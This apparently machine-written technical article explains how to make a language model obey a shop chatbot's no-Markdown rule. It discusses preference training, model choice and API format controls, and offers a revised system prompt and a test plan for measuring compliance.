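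Adding preference training to supervised fine-tuning can raise compliance substantially. Zeng and colleagues report results for models trained on RealGuardrails, a dataset of about 18,500 requests and about 10,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, built from 1,850 real system prompts. On IHEval's rule conflicts, supervised fine-tuning alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance only from 17.8% to 25.2%. Adding direct preference optimization (DPO) raised it to 64.9%, still below the 70.8% that V-Steer achieved without training.

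Training a model to follow one kind of rule can make it worse at following another. In Qwen2.5-7B, DPO raised compliance with format-type rules from 24.9% to 53.3%, but lowered compliance with safety rules from 61.2% to 20.7%. A fine-tuned model may also learn a shortcut, such as responding to a rule's position instead of its role. The developer has to test the shop's other rules after training, and repeat the training when a better base model comes out.

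Switching models is often easier and can make a large difference, as MOSAIC's results for dash lists showed. The developer should compare candidates on the shop's own questions, because a model that prioritizes instructions well may still have a strong tendency to use Markdown.

A new model can also break existing format controls. Developers used to write the first few characters of Claude's answer, such as an opening brace, so it would continue in JSON. Models from Claude 4.6 onward return an error if a request does this. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also return an error if a program forces them to call a tool, which was another way to get structured output. Anthropic recommends letting Opus 5.5 choose when to call the tool and using strict tool definitions, which constrain the data the model sends.

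A newer model that formats less by default, such as Claude Fable 5.1, may also make some old instructions unnecessary. The shop should keep its ban because of the chat window, but it may be able to remove the extra warnings around the ban.

### A revised prompt and a test plan for the shop

The shop's developer could replace "ALWAYS answer in plain text. NO MARKDOWN" with this opening:

> You answer customers' questions about deliveries and refunds.
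>
> Write in short paragraphs of full sentences. Don't use Markdown or bullet characters, because our chat window shows formatting symbols as raw characters. If there are several options, describe each in its own sentence.
>
> If a customer asks for a table or a list, say briefly that the chat can't display one and give the same information in sentences. You may write a symbol such as an asterisk if the customer asks about it.
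>
> For example, if a customer asks how to return a parcel, a good answer would be: "You can print a return label from your order page. Stick it on the box and leave the box at any post office. We'll send your refund once the parcel reaches us."
>
> If a customer asks for a table of delivery options, a good answer would be: "I can't show a table in this chat, but there are two options. Standard delivery costs £4 and takes three days. Express delivery costs £8 and arrives the next day."

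The developer then adds the two pages on deliveries and refunds, rewritten as plain paragraphs, and deletes any rule that asks for bullets or headings. The examples should match the shop's real policies, since the model may repeat the examples' prices and times.

The test plan uses the same model version and settings throughout:

1. Collect 200 customer questions that usually produce Markdown when the prompt contains no formatting rule. Add 50 requests for a table or list and 50 conversations with at least ten earlier exchanges. Set aside half of each group for the final test.

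2. Run the old and new prompts on the other half. Check for asterisks, backticks, hash signs, hyphens at the start of a line and "•" characters, and read at least 30 answers to confirm that they are useful and don't read like lists without bullets.

3. Look at the three groups separately. If only the long conversations fail, add a reminder after each customer message. If only the requests for tables fail, try a model that gives the system prompt more authority. If ordinary questions fail too, look for a contradictory rule or try a model with a weaker Markdown habit.

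4. Add one retry, then convert any answer that still fails. Record compliance before and after these steps, because a good final rate can hide a prompt that has stopped working.

5. Run the chosen setup on the questions set aside at the start, twice each. If 198 of the 200 answers to ordinary questions pass, the 95% interval is about 96% to 99.7%. Repeat this test whenever the model, the system prompt or the software that builds the messages changes.
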